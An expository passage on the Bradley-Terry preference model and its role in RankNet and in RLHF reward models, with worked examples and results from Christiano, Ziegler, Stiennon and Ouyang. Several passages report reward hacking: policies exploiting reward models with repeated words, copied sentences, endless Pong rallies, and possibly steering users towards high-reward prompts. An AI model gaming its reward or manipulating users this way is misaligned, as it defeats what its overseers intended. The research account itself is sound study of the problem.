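The Bradley-Terry model is a form of *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Glickman shows this by describing each game with a list containing 1 for player i, −1 for his opponent j and 0 for everyone else. The weights are the players' scores, so the weighted sum is s_i − s_j, which σ turns into the probability that i wins.

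Other measurements can be added to the list. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, included differences in length and formatting between the two answers. They measured the difference in length as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so that 20 words against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. Each model keeps its own score, but the regression now attributes part of its success to style. With this correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest effect of the style features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may also remove real quality, since a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

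The same method can correct for biases in voting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company added two such features in May 2026, when it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. One corrects for a bias towards the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage a model has when the earlier part of the conversation was written by a model from the same company.

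One can go further and drop the separate scores altogether. If x_i is the list of item i's features and w is a list of weights, the score is the weighted sum w · x_i, and

P(i beats j) = σ(w · x_i − w · x_j) = σ(w · (x_i − x_j)).

This is logistic regression on the differences between the items' features. Its gradient for one comparison is (S − p)(x_i − x_j), which reduces to Elo's update when the features only identify the players. The number of weights now depends on the number of features, and the model can score an item that nobody has compared before. But it gives the same score to any two items with the same features, however often one beats the other. A weighted sum also cannot represent a feature that helps in some circumstances and hurts in others, unless someone adds a feature for that combination.

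### RankNet

Researchers at Microsoft replaced the weighted sum with a neural network to rank search results. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, called their system RankNet. The network computes a score f(x) from the features of a page and a query. For two pages returned for the same query, let o = f(x_i) − f(x_j), and let P̄ be the target probability that page i should rank higher. The loss is

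C = −P̄ · o + ln(1 + e^o).

If page i should certainly rank higher, P̄ is 1 and the loss becomes −ln σ(o), the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of one win. If the pages should rank equally, P̄ is ½ and the loss is lowest when their scores are equal, which corresponds to Zermelo's treatment of draws. When the scores put a pair in the wrong order, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the difference between them. Burges and colleagues expected this to make RankNet less sensitive to mislabelled pairs than a squared error would.

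To train the network, one computes the scores of both pages with the same weights. The gradient of the loss is then

(σ(o) − P̄) · (gradient of f(x_i) − gradient of f(x_j)).

The first factor is again the difference between the predicted and the actual result. Each comparison changes weights that all pages share, whereas an Elo update changes only the two players' ratings.

Burges and colleagues knew Bradley and Terry's paper but considered its assumption of underlying strengths too restrictive, because no set of strengths makes A certain to beat both B and C, and B certain to beat C. But their RankNet formula cannot produce certainty from finite scores either, and their rule for combining probabilities is equivalent to Good's multiplication of odds. For finite scores, RankNet is therefore the Bradley-Terry model with a neural network computing the scores.

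Its data came from a commercial search engine and covered 17,004 queries, with up to 1,000 pages per query and 569 features per page. People had rated some of the pages from 1 to 5, and the researchers added a sample of unrated pages as examples of low relevance. The training set of 11,336 queries yielded 3,464,289 pairs, which were derived from ratings of individual pages rather than from direct human comparisons.

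Burges and colleagues compared RankNet with earlier methods, including PRank and RankProp. PRank learns thresholds between relevance levels, while RankProp repeatedly adjusts numerical targets to fit the desired order. They measured quality with a score that puts most weight on the highest places and equals 1 when the top 15 results are perfectly ordered.

| Method | Quality on test queries | Training time |
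|---|---|---|
| PRank, linear | 0.412 | 11 minutes |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 minutes |
| RankNet, linear | 0.477 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 | 5 hours 51 minutes |

Each quality figure has a margin of error of about 0.01. The two-layer network's advantage over the linear version was not statistically significant, so most of the improvement over PRank seems to come from the training method rather than the network. On artificial data, the benefit of a second layer depended on how the correct order was generated. When another small network had generated it, two layers ranked 97.7 per cent of pairs correctly and a linear function 90.1 per cent, but both ranked only about 69 per cent correctly when a random polynomial had generated it.

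Microsoft's search engine used three generations of ranking algorithms, starting with RankNet, according to Microsoft's retrospective *RankNet*. The third, which Bing was using when the retrospective appeared, consisted of decision trees rather than a neural network.

### Preference-based reinforcement learning before 2017

In reinforcement learning, a programmer normally writes the reward function that a system learns to maximize. This is difficult when people can recognize good behaviour but can't easily define it. Several groups therefore tried to learn from comparisons of behaviour.

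Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a method in 2012 in which an expert compares each new demonstration with the best one so far. The method scores behaviour by a weighted sum of features and penalizes any comparison in which the preferred behaviour does not outscore the other by a fixed margin. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this penalty does not come from a probability model. In simulations of driving an underpowered car up a hill and of planning cancer treatment, a couple of dozen comparisons were enough to learn a competent strategy.

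Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, also in 2012, learned from an expert's choices between pairs of short runs that began in the same state. They assumed that the expert tends to prefer the run closer to an ideal strategy, and calculated the probability of each choice from the normal curve, as Thurstone had done. Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues compared individual actions by simulating the results of each, and learned to rank them without estimating a reward.

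These experiments used small simulated problems, and Akrour and colleagues' method also depended on well-chosen features. A neural network could learn its own features, but it would need far more comparisons, and a person has to watch two attempts to make each one. RankNet's designers had obtained millions of pairs with less work per pair, because rating fifty pages for one query can yield up to 1,225 pairs.

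## The pairwise loss in reward models, 2017 to 2022

### The loss and its gradient

The loss that trains most reward models is Zermelo's likelihood in different notation. Let r_i = ln u_i be the reward of item i. Suppose a data set contains N independent comparisons, and in each of them someone preferred an item w to an item l. The probability of all these choices under the Bradley-Terry model is the product of σ(r_w − r_l) over the comparisons. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and dividing by N gives the *pairwise loss*:

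L = −(1/N) · Σ ln σ(r_w − r_l).

Dividing by N has no effect on which rewards are best, but it makes losses comparable between large and small data sets.

Suppose first that every item has its own reward, which can take any value. As in Elo's update, the derivative of one comparison's log-likelihood with respect to r_i is i's actual result minus the predicted one. The loss has the opposite sign. With k_ij comparisons between i and j, and g_i wins for i in total, adding up all of i's comparisons gives

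N · ∂L/∂r_i = Σ_j k_ij · σ(r_i − r_j) − g_i = expected wins of i − actual wins of i.

Gradient descent on the loss adds to each item's reward an amount proportional to its actual wins minus its expected wins. The rewards stop changing when the two are equal for every item, which is the condition in Zermelo's equation (8).

In the tournament where A beat B 2–1 and B beat C 2–1, equal rewards give every comparison a probability of ½ and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The table shows what happens if each step adds an item's actual wins minus its expected wins to its reward.

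| Step | Rewards of A, B, C | Expected wins | Loss per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 3, 1.5 | 0.6931 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 1.87, 3, 1.13 | 0.6407 |
| 2 | 0.63, 0, −0.63 | 1.96, 3, 1.04 | 0.6369 |
| Limit | 0.69, 0, −0.69 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.6365 |

The limiting rewards are ln 2, 0 and −ln 2. The differences between them match those between ln 4, ln 2 and 0, the logarithms of Zermelo's strengths, so both sets have a loss of 0.637. No other rewards give a lower loss, because each item won at least once in every pair compared. The item with the higher reward won only four of the six comparisons. A reward model's accuracy is similarly limited when people disagree about which response is better.

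A neural reward model computes r(x, y) from a prompt x and a response y. In the standard design, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. As in RankNet, all responses share the same weights, so training cannot adjust one reward without affecting others. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is a sum over all responses. Each response contributes its expected wins minus its actual wins, multiplied by the derivative of its reward with respect to that weight.

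### Comparing short clips of behaviour

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues aimed to train agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games without access to the reward function programmed for each task. They showed people pairs of clips from these tasks, each lasting one or two seconds. A contractor usually needed three to five seconds to choose a clip, call the two equally good or decline to compare them.

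People judged whole clips, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every moment. Christiano and colleagues therefore had a network assign a reward to each moment and added these up over the clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with exp(R) as the strength of a clip. The loss is

−Σ [μ₁ · ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ · ln P(clip 2 preferred)],

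where μ₁ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if he chose clip 2 and ½ if he called them equal. The last case is Zermelo's rule for draws. Comparisons that people declined to make don't enter the sum. Adding up the rewards assumes that people don't care when in a clip something good happens, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. For clips this short, it seems a mild assumption.

They also changed the formula to allow for careless answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, an upset becomes ever less likely as the difference in rewards grows, but a person may press the wrong button however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the answer was random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. If someone picks the clip whose total reward is 5 points lower, the allowance reduces the loss for that comparison from 5.01 to 2.88. If the difference is 10 points,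 the loss falls from 10.00 to 2.99. The allowance also reduces the effect of such an answer on the rewards, to about a ninth of its usual size when the difference is 5 points. Because comparisons with a clear favourite count for less, expected wins no longer have to equal actual wins at the minimum of the loss. Christiano and colleagues found the allowance helpful in early experiments but left it out of their later tests of individual components, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed.

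"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) compares its preference model to Elo ratings in chess. The difference in predicted reward between two options estimates the probability that a person will choose one over the other, just as the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other. The correspondence is exact for the logistic version of Elo's system.

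On the eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task came close to the results of training on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system made substantial progress on most of them but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do repeated backflips, a task with no programmed reward to compare with, after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

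Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons are better than numerical scores. They had a program report the true total reward of each clip and trained the network to predict that number. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than predicting which clip was better, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On the Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons therefore seem to help partly because they don't depend on the scale of the rewards. Bradley had made a similar argument about tasters who use different parts of a scoring sheet.

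### Choosing the best of four texts

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the same approach from games to language. The researchers took a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 and trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

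A person who compares two summaries first has to read the article. Ziegler and colleagues offered four options at a time to spread this cost over more of them. If the person picked option b, the loss is

−ln [exp(r_b) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))].

The paper's formula omits the minus sign, evidently by mistake, since minimizing it as written would make the chosen text less likely. The loss applies Luce's rule for choosing from a set, and with two options it reduces to the pairwise loss.

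Splitting the choice into three pairwise wins for option b would treat one judgment as three independent ones and give a different loss. If the strengths are 4, 2, 1 and 1 and the person chooses the strongest option, Luce's rule gives this choice a probability of 4/8 and a loss of 0.69. The three pairwise wins have a combined probability of 4/6 · 4/5 · 4/5, or 0.43, and a loss of 0.85.

The four-way choice relies on Luce's axiom, which fails for near-duplicates such as the red and blue buses. All four texts came from the same language model and prompt, and Ziegler and colleagues mention that similar outputs were common. Two almost identical texts may split the choices that either would have received alone, which would make the fitted rewards too low for both.

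The researchers had first asked labelers, the people who judge the texts, for ratings from 1 to 10, which in principle carry more information. But reliable labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model's texts changed. Labelers still often disagreed when choosing the best of four texts. Two labelers made the same choice 38 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 46 per cent for Reddit summaries, and two of the researchers did so about 61 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 25 per cent.

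About 5,000 choices were enough for the style tasks. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for each data set, but the result was less satisfactory because the trained model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71 per cent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98 per cent in its news summaries. Labelers still preferred its summaries to those written by people in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit and 84 per cent for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source slightly better.

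Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Some labelers may also have checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. The loss uses only the labelers' choices, so it can't be used to tell these explanations apart from a real preference for copied text. Maximum likelihood recovers what labelers tend to pick, which here differed from what the researchers wanted.

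### Pairs of summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts and to the plain pairwise loss. A labeler read two summaries of the same post and indicated on a nine-point scale which was better and how confidently. Training used only which summary the labeler preferred. They did not explain in their main text why they went back from four options to two. They did argue for collecting better judgments, and to get them they trained their labelers, answered questions in a chat room and regularly measured how often labelers agreed with the researchers. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time.

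The published data set contains 64,832 comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained using such comparisons, wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the Reddit authors' own in 61 per cent of cases. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The models trained using comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the gain. Correcting for length lowered the figure for a version with 6.7 billion parameters by about five points, to roughly 65 per cent.

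Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on new ones by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Its accuracy could not rise much further, because two labelers agreed only 72 per cent of the time on the training comparisons. Taking the majority choice of three labelers increased their agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but Stiennon and colleagues collected only one judgment for most pairs so that they could cover as many pairs as possible.

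They also tested the reward model on summaries that labelers had improved with small edits. It scored the improved version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred that version 84.1 per cent of the time. When the edits shortened the summary, these figures fell to 62.6 and 76.4 per cent. The reward model had apparently learned to favour length more than people do.

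Stiennon and colleagues interpreted the rewards as Bradley-Terry scores. They removed some Reddit summaries from their training data and later found that the reward model scored these at least 0.5 lower on average than the rest. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.6, they took this to mean that people were 1.6 times less likely to prefer the removed summaries. With a gap of 0.5, the higher-scoring summary would win about 62 per cent of paired comparisons.

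### Rankings split into pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Its prompts covered many more tasks than summarization, and most came from customers of OpenAI, its developer. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations and comparisons.

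To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. With about 33,000 prompts for training the reward model, this gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

At first they shuffled all the pairs into one data set, as if they were separate comparisons. The reward model then *overfitted* within a single pass through the data: it learned the training examples too closely and predicted new choices less well. The reason is that pairs from the same ranking repeat much of the same information. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the network adjusts its weights to that response up to eight times. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

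loss for one prompt = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · Σ ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where the sum runs over the pairs in the ranking and y_w is the higher-ranked response of each pair. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight, so a ranking of nine doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four. The method is also cheaper, because the network computes each response's reward once and reuses it in every pair. Accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

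The formula treats a ranking as the result of a small round robin. For A, B and C with strengths 4 : 2 : 1, the three pairs in the ranking A, B, C have a combined probability of 2/3 · 4/5 · 2/3, or 0.356. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of choices, the probability is 0.381. The pairwise product is too low because some of the probability goes to cycles, which a ranking cannot contain. This doesn't bias the rewards if people rank by the Plackett-Luce model, since each pair taken alone then follows the Bradley-Terry model. But the pairs are not independent, so margins of error based on the number of pairs would greatly overstate the precision of the rewards.

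Labelers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 in 85 per cent of cases. They even preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT, because its training and its main test relied on similar labelers and prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues checked for this, labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

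Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on four fifths of the labelers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of the training labelers' choices and 69.6 per cent of the others'. The training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, so the models predicted their choices about as well as one labeler predicts another's. The labelers were a small group of mostly English-speaking contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that the group's preferences represent everyone's.

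### Adding a margin

A plain pairwise loss ignores how strongly a labeler preferred one response. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a language model whose developers asked labelers to grade their preferences and used the grades in the loss:

−ln σ(r_w − r_l − m).

The *margin* m depends on the grade. One version used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and another used 3, 2, 1 and 0, with the largest value for responses that labelers called significantly better. If two responses have equal rewards, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.69 to 3.05. The loss falls back to 0.69 only when the preferred response's reward is 3 points higher, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart for much longer.

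With a margin m, the expression inside the logarithm, σ(r_w − r_l − m), is no longer the probability of a choice. If the rewards are equal and the margin is 1, each response has a 27 per cent chance of winning, which adds up to only 54 per cent. One can interpret the expression as the chance that a labeler prefers response w to response l by at least the given grade. But the margin loss never penalizes a reward gap for being too large, whereas a loss based on the exact grade would do so when the preference was slight.

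If every comparison among A, B and C has a margin of 1, the difference between A's reward and B's that minimizes the loss increases from 0.69 to 1.20. As a Bradley-Terry score difference, 1.20 implies that A beats B 77 per cent of the time, but A won only two games out of three. With the margin, the expected wins no longer match the actual ones.

In the developers' tests, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner. It also made the scores more extreme, splitting them into a high and a low group. Both effects were stronger with the larger margin. A margin may therefore be useful if the aim is to pick the better response, but it makes the rewards less reliable as log-odds.

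Grading each preference takes extra work from labelers, so *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's own confidence. It reports gains in accuracy and in later training. An even simpler version uses one fixed margin for all pairs, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes as a common extension.

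### Training against the fitted reward

After fitting the reward model, developers train the language model, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning, to produce higher-scoring responses. Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues all used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each step.

The reward model has seen only texts of the kind that people compared, and its scores may be meaningless for others. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let ρ(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y for some prompt, and π(y) the probability under the policy. The policy then receives

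R(y) = r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/ρ(y)).

If the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to write a certain response, that response loses β · 0.69 points. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the policy's own responses is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from ρ to π. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The policy thus maximizes

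average reward − β · KL(π, ρ).

This problem has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their training:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why it is best, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

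β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards ln 4, ln 2 and 0, and the starting model writes each of them a third of the time.

| β | Probabilities under the best policy | Average reward | Divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.69 | 0 |
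| 1 | 57%, 29%, 14% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 76%, 19%, 5% | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.0% | 1.39 | 1.09 |

With β = 1, the probabilities are in the ratio 4:2:1, so the policy produces each response with probability proportional to its Zermelo strength. With a smaller β, the policy puts more probability on the response with the highest reward, even though people would prefer the second response in one out of three comparisons between the two.

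Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the best policy, but doubling them has the same effect as halving β. The scale of the rewards therefore matters, although it wouldn't affect a ranking. The pairwise loss fixes that scale by making reward differences equal to log-odds. Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues kept that scale and only shifted the rewards so that human-written responses averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled their rewards to have a variance of 1, so their values of β are not directly comparable with those in the later papers.

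Without the penalty, the policy in one of Ziegler and colleagues' tests produced strings of repeated words that scored well as cheerful text. Stiennon and colleagues studied weaker versions of the same problem by training policies with different values of β. As they relaxed the penalty, people at first liked the summaries better. Further training raised the predicted preference but lowered the real one, until people judged summaries with higher rewards to be worse. The pairwise loss does not reflect this decline, because it measures the reward model's errors only on texts that people have already compared.

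Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. Christiano and colleagues did so throughout, and also tried using only comparisons from the beginning. In Pong, the system trained only on those early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that new comparisons made no difference on the style tasks, but for summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with new comparisons in roughly two thirds of cases. The team also found continuous collection hard to manage, and recommended gathering comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, as Stiennon and colleagues then did.

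The penalty keeps the policy's text fluent, but it cannot correct a wrong reward. During an overnight run by Ziegler and colleagues, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while training still kept the policy close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by the time the researchers woke up, the policy was responding to every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text.

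Ouyang and colleagues added a third term. Their policy had become worse at some standard language tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. They therefore also rewarded it for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data:

average of [r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/ρ(y))] + γ · average of ln π(text).

The number γ sets the weight of this term. Adding the term greatly reduced the drops in performance on the language tests but did not eliminate them, and labelers liked the responses about as much as before.

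### What the four papers cite

Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper for their model and describe it as a special case of a choice rule by Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. They also cite Elo's book on chess ratings, but they do not cite Zermelo.

The three later papers do not cite Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, Luce or Elo. Ziegler and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues for the idea of asking people to choose, and Ouyang and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues for the loss. Stiennon and colleagues say that their approach to reward modelling comes from research on learning to rank, which includes RankNet, and cite a textbook on the subject.

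Paul Christiano is an author of all four papers, so each group included someone who knew Bradley and Terry's work. Unlike Ford in 1957, the later researchers were therefore not rediscovering the formula. By 2019 the loss was probably familiar enough that citing recent work seemed sufficient. Nothing in the four papers suggests that Zermelo influenced them directly.

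## What happens to Zermelo's conditions in a neural reward model

Zermelo could guarantee a unique set of finite strengths, up to a common factor, only for irreducible tournaments. Comparisons of text responses rarely form one. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast these comparisons with the votes on Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. In a typical data set for a reward model, each response appears in a single comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate rewards from random pairs takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is roughly a million comparisons, while the typical data set would have 50,000.

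### Constants for each prompt

Developers usually ask people to compare responses to the same prompt. The responses to two different prompts are then incomparable groups in Zermelo's sense, and any ratio between their strengths fits the results equally well. In terms of rewards, we can add any number c(x) to all the rewards for a prompt x, because

σ([r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

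*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition.

Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the best policy. If training penalizes moving away from the starting model with weight β, the constant multiplies every response's probability by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1. The constant also doesn't change which of several responses to the same prompt scores highest. A large constant can still make training noisier, unless the algorithm subtracts an average reward for each prompt.

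Rewards cannot safely be compared across prompts. Suppose two poems for one prompt have rewards of 3 and 2, and two solutions to a maths problem have rewards of 1 and 0. A developer who keeps only responses with rewards above 1.5 will keep both poems and discard both solutions. Subtracting 2 from the poems' rewards would fit the comparisons just as well, but the same cut-off would then remove all four responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward is not the probability that a response is correct. It recommends an additional calibration step before using rewards to decide which model should handle a question or whether a response is safe.

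Comparing two policies by their average rewards is fair if both answer the same prompts. In a conversation, however, a policy's earlier replies influence what the user writes next. If training adds up the rewards over several turns, the policy can increase the total by steering the user towards prompts with high constants.

The constants cannot vary independently in a neural network, because all responses share its weights, but the comparisons still may not determine them. Suppose one feature equals 1 for every response to a programming question and 0 for all others. Both responses in a comparison have the same value, so the feature cancels out of the reward difference. The pairwise loss then has zero gradient for the feature's weight and leaves it at its initial value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that, for linear rewards, comparisons identify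 only the weight directions that affect reward differences.

Features that vary among the responses to a prompt, such as politeness, let the network apply what it learns on one prompt to other prompts. But *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that rewards can be meaningfully compared only between responses or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data.

### Comparisons across prompts

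Comparing responses to different prompts would connect the groups. Sun and colleagues recommend it for another reason, that it can make labels more reliable. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality. For example, suppose the rewards of responses to one prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and a person picks the better of two responses with probability σ(reward gap). When both responses are to the same prompt, that person is right 67.5 per cent of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, responses to different prompts differ more, and the figure rises to 72.5 per cent.

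Sun and colleagues tested this with six language models and two data sets. Reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than those trained on the same number of ordinary comparisons. The gain depended on how similar the responses to each prompt were. When the researchers used the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, ordinary comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. When they used the best and worst responses, the advantage shrank. Randomly chosen pairs had reward differences similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that the problem is common in practice.

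An existing reward model supplied all the labels in these experiments. It scores every response, so it can always rank a poem against a proof. People may not be able to make such comparisons consistently, and someone who prefers the poem may simply like poetry. If the labelling model had itself learned from same-prompt comparisons, its constants for different prompts would also be arbitrary.

### One-sided results and infinite rewards

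Responses to the same prompt cause a different difficulty. If one person compares two of them once, the loser has no win over the winner, so each response is a prime tournament of its own and the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap grows. A strict ranking of nine responses by one labeler has the same problem, because all its pairwise results agree with the ranking and the nine responses form nine prime tournaments. If each response's reward can vary independently, the loss approaches its lower limit of zero only as all the gaps become infinite. This happens whether 51 or 99 per cent of people would have agreed with the labeler.

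Shared weights can keep the rewards finite. Suppose the reward is a weight w times the response's length in hundreds of words, and people choose the longer response in 60 of 100 comparisons between responses that differ by 100 words. These comparisons are equivalent to 100 games between two players, "longer" and "shorter", of which "longer" wins 60. The likelihood is therefore highest at w = ln(60/40), or about 0.41, even if each response appears only once.

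With several features, a finite maximum exists unless some change in the weights would increase the preferred response's lead in at least one comparison and reduce it in none. This generalizes Zermelo's argument. If each feature identifies one player, and an upper group has won all its games against a lower one, raising every score in the upper group by the same amount is such a change.

Large networks often have enough weights to fit every comparison in the training data. The layer that produces the reward is usually linear, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) notes. Once such a model orders all the training pairs correctly, doubling the weights of this layer doubles every reward gap and lowers the loss. There is no finite best fit, so the size of the gaps depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights or rewards.

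The table shows this for one comparison between two responses that start with equal rewards. In the first three rows, each step adds half of (actual wins − expected wins) for each response to its reward. In the last three, the loss includes a penalty of c times the sum of the squared rewards, and training continues until the loss is as low as possible.

| Training | Reward gap | Implied chance of the recorded choice |
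|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, no penalty | 2.3 | 91% |
| 100 steps, no penalty | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 steps, no penalty | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| Penalty with c = 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Penalty with c = 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| Penalty with c = 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% |

Penalizing squared rewards is equivalent to assuming a normal prior distribution, so it resembles the remedy Glickman recommended for players who lose every game. If each response has its own reward, the penalty also fixes each prompt's additive constant by making the prompt's rewards add up to zero. This is only a convention, since a prompt with excellent responses gets the same average reward as one with terrible responses.

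The size of the reward gaps matters when developers train a policy, because doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either response and β is 1. The best policy will write the preferred response 91 per cent of the time if the reward model trained for ten steps, and 99 per cent of the time if it trained for a hundred. Training a policy directly on comparisons does not avoid this problem.

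### Estimation error with known features

More data helps if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Suppose the first of two responses wins with probability p and the reward model predicts q. The average loss is then

−p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = p. With unlimited comparisons, the true rewards therefore minimize the loss, provided that the model can represent them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves a version of this result. But it doesn't show how many comparisons are enough, or that training will find the minimum.

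Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, answered the first question for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. They limited the size of the features and the weights. These limits do the work of irreducibility, because they keep every reward finite. If the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

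√(average of (estimated gap − true gap)²) ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The average is over the n comparisons in the data, and C is a constant. Here γ = σ(m) · (1 − σ(m)), where m is the largest reward gap that the limits allow. When each feature identifies a single response, the coverage condition holds if chains of comparisons connect all the responses.

Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. Raising m from 2 to 4 makes the bound about six times as large. When two responses are very unequal, the same one almost always wins, so comparing them gives little information about the size of the gap.

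### When a small average error misleads a policy

The bound is weak for responses that people seldom compared. Zhu and colleagues show the danger with four responses and three features, whose true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse than response 3 but has a 27 per cent chance of winning their comparison. The last column shows roughly what maximum likelihood gives when response 2 wins and n is large.

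| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
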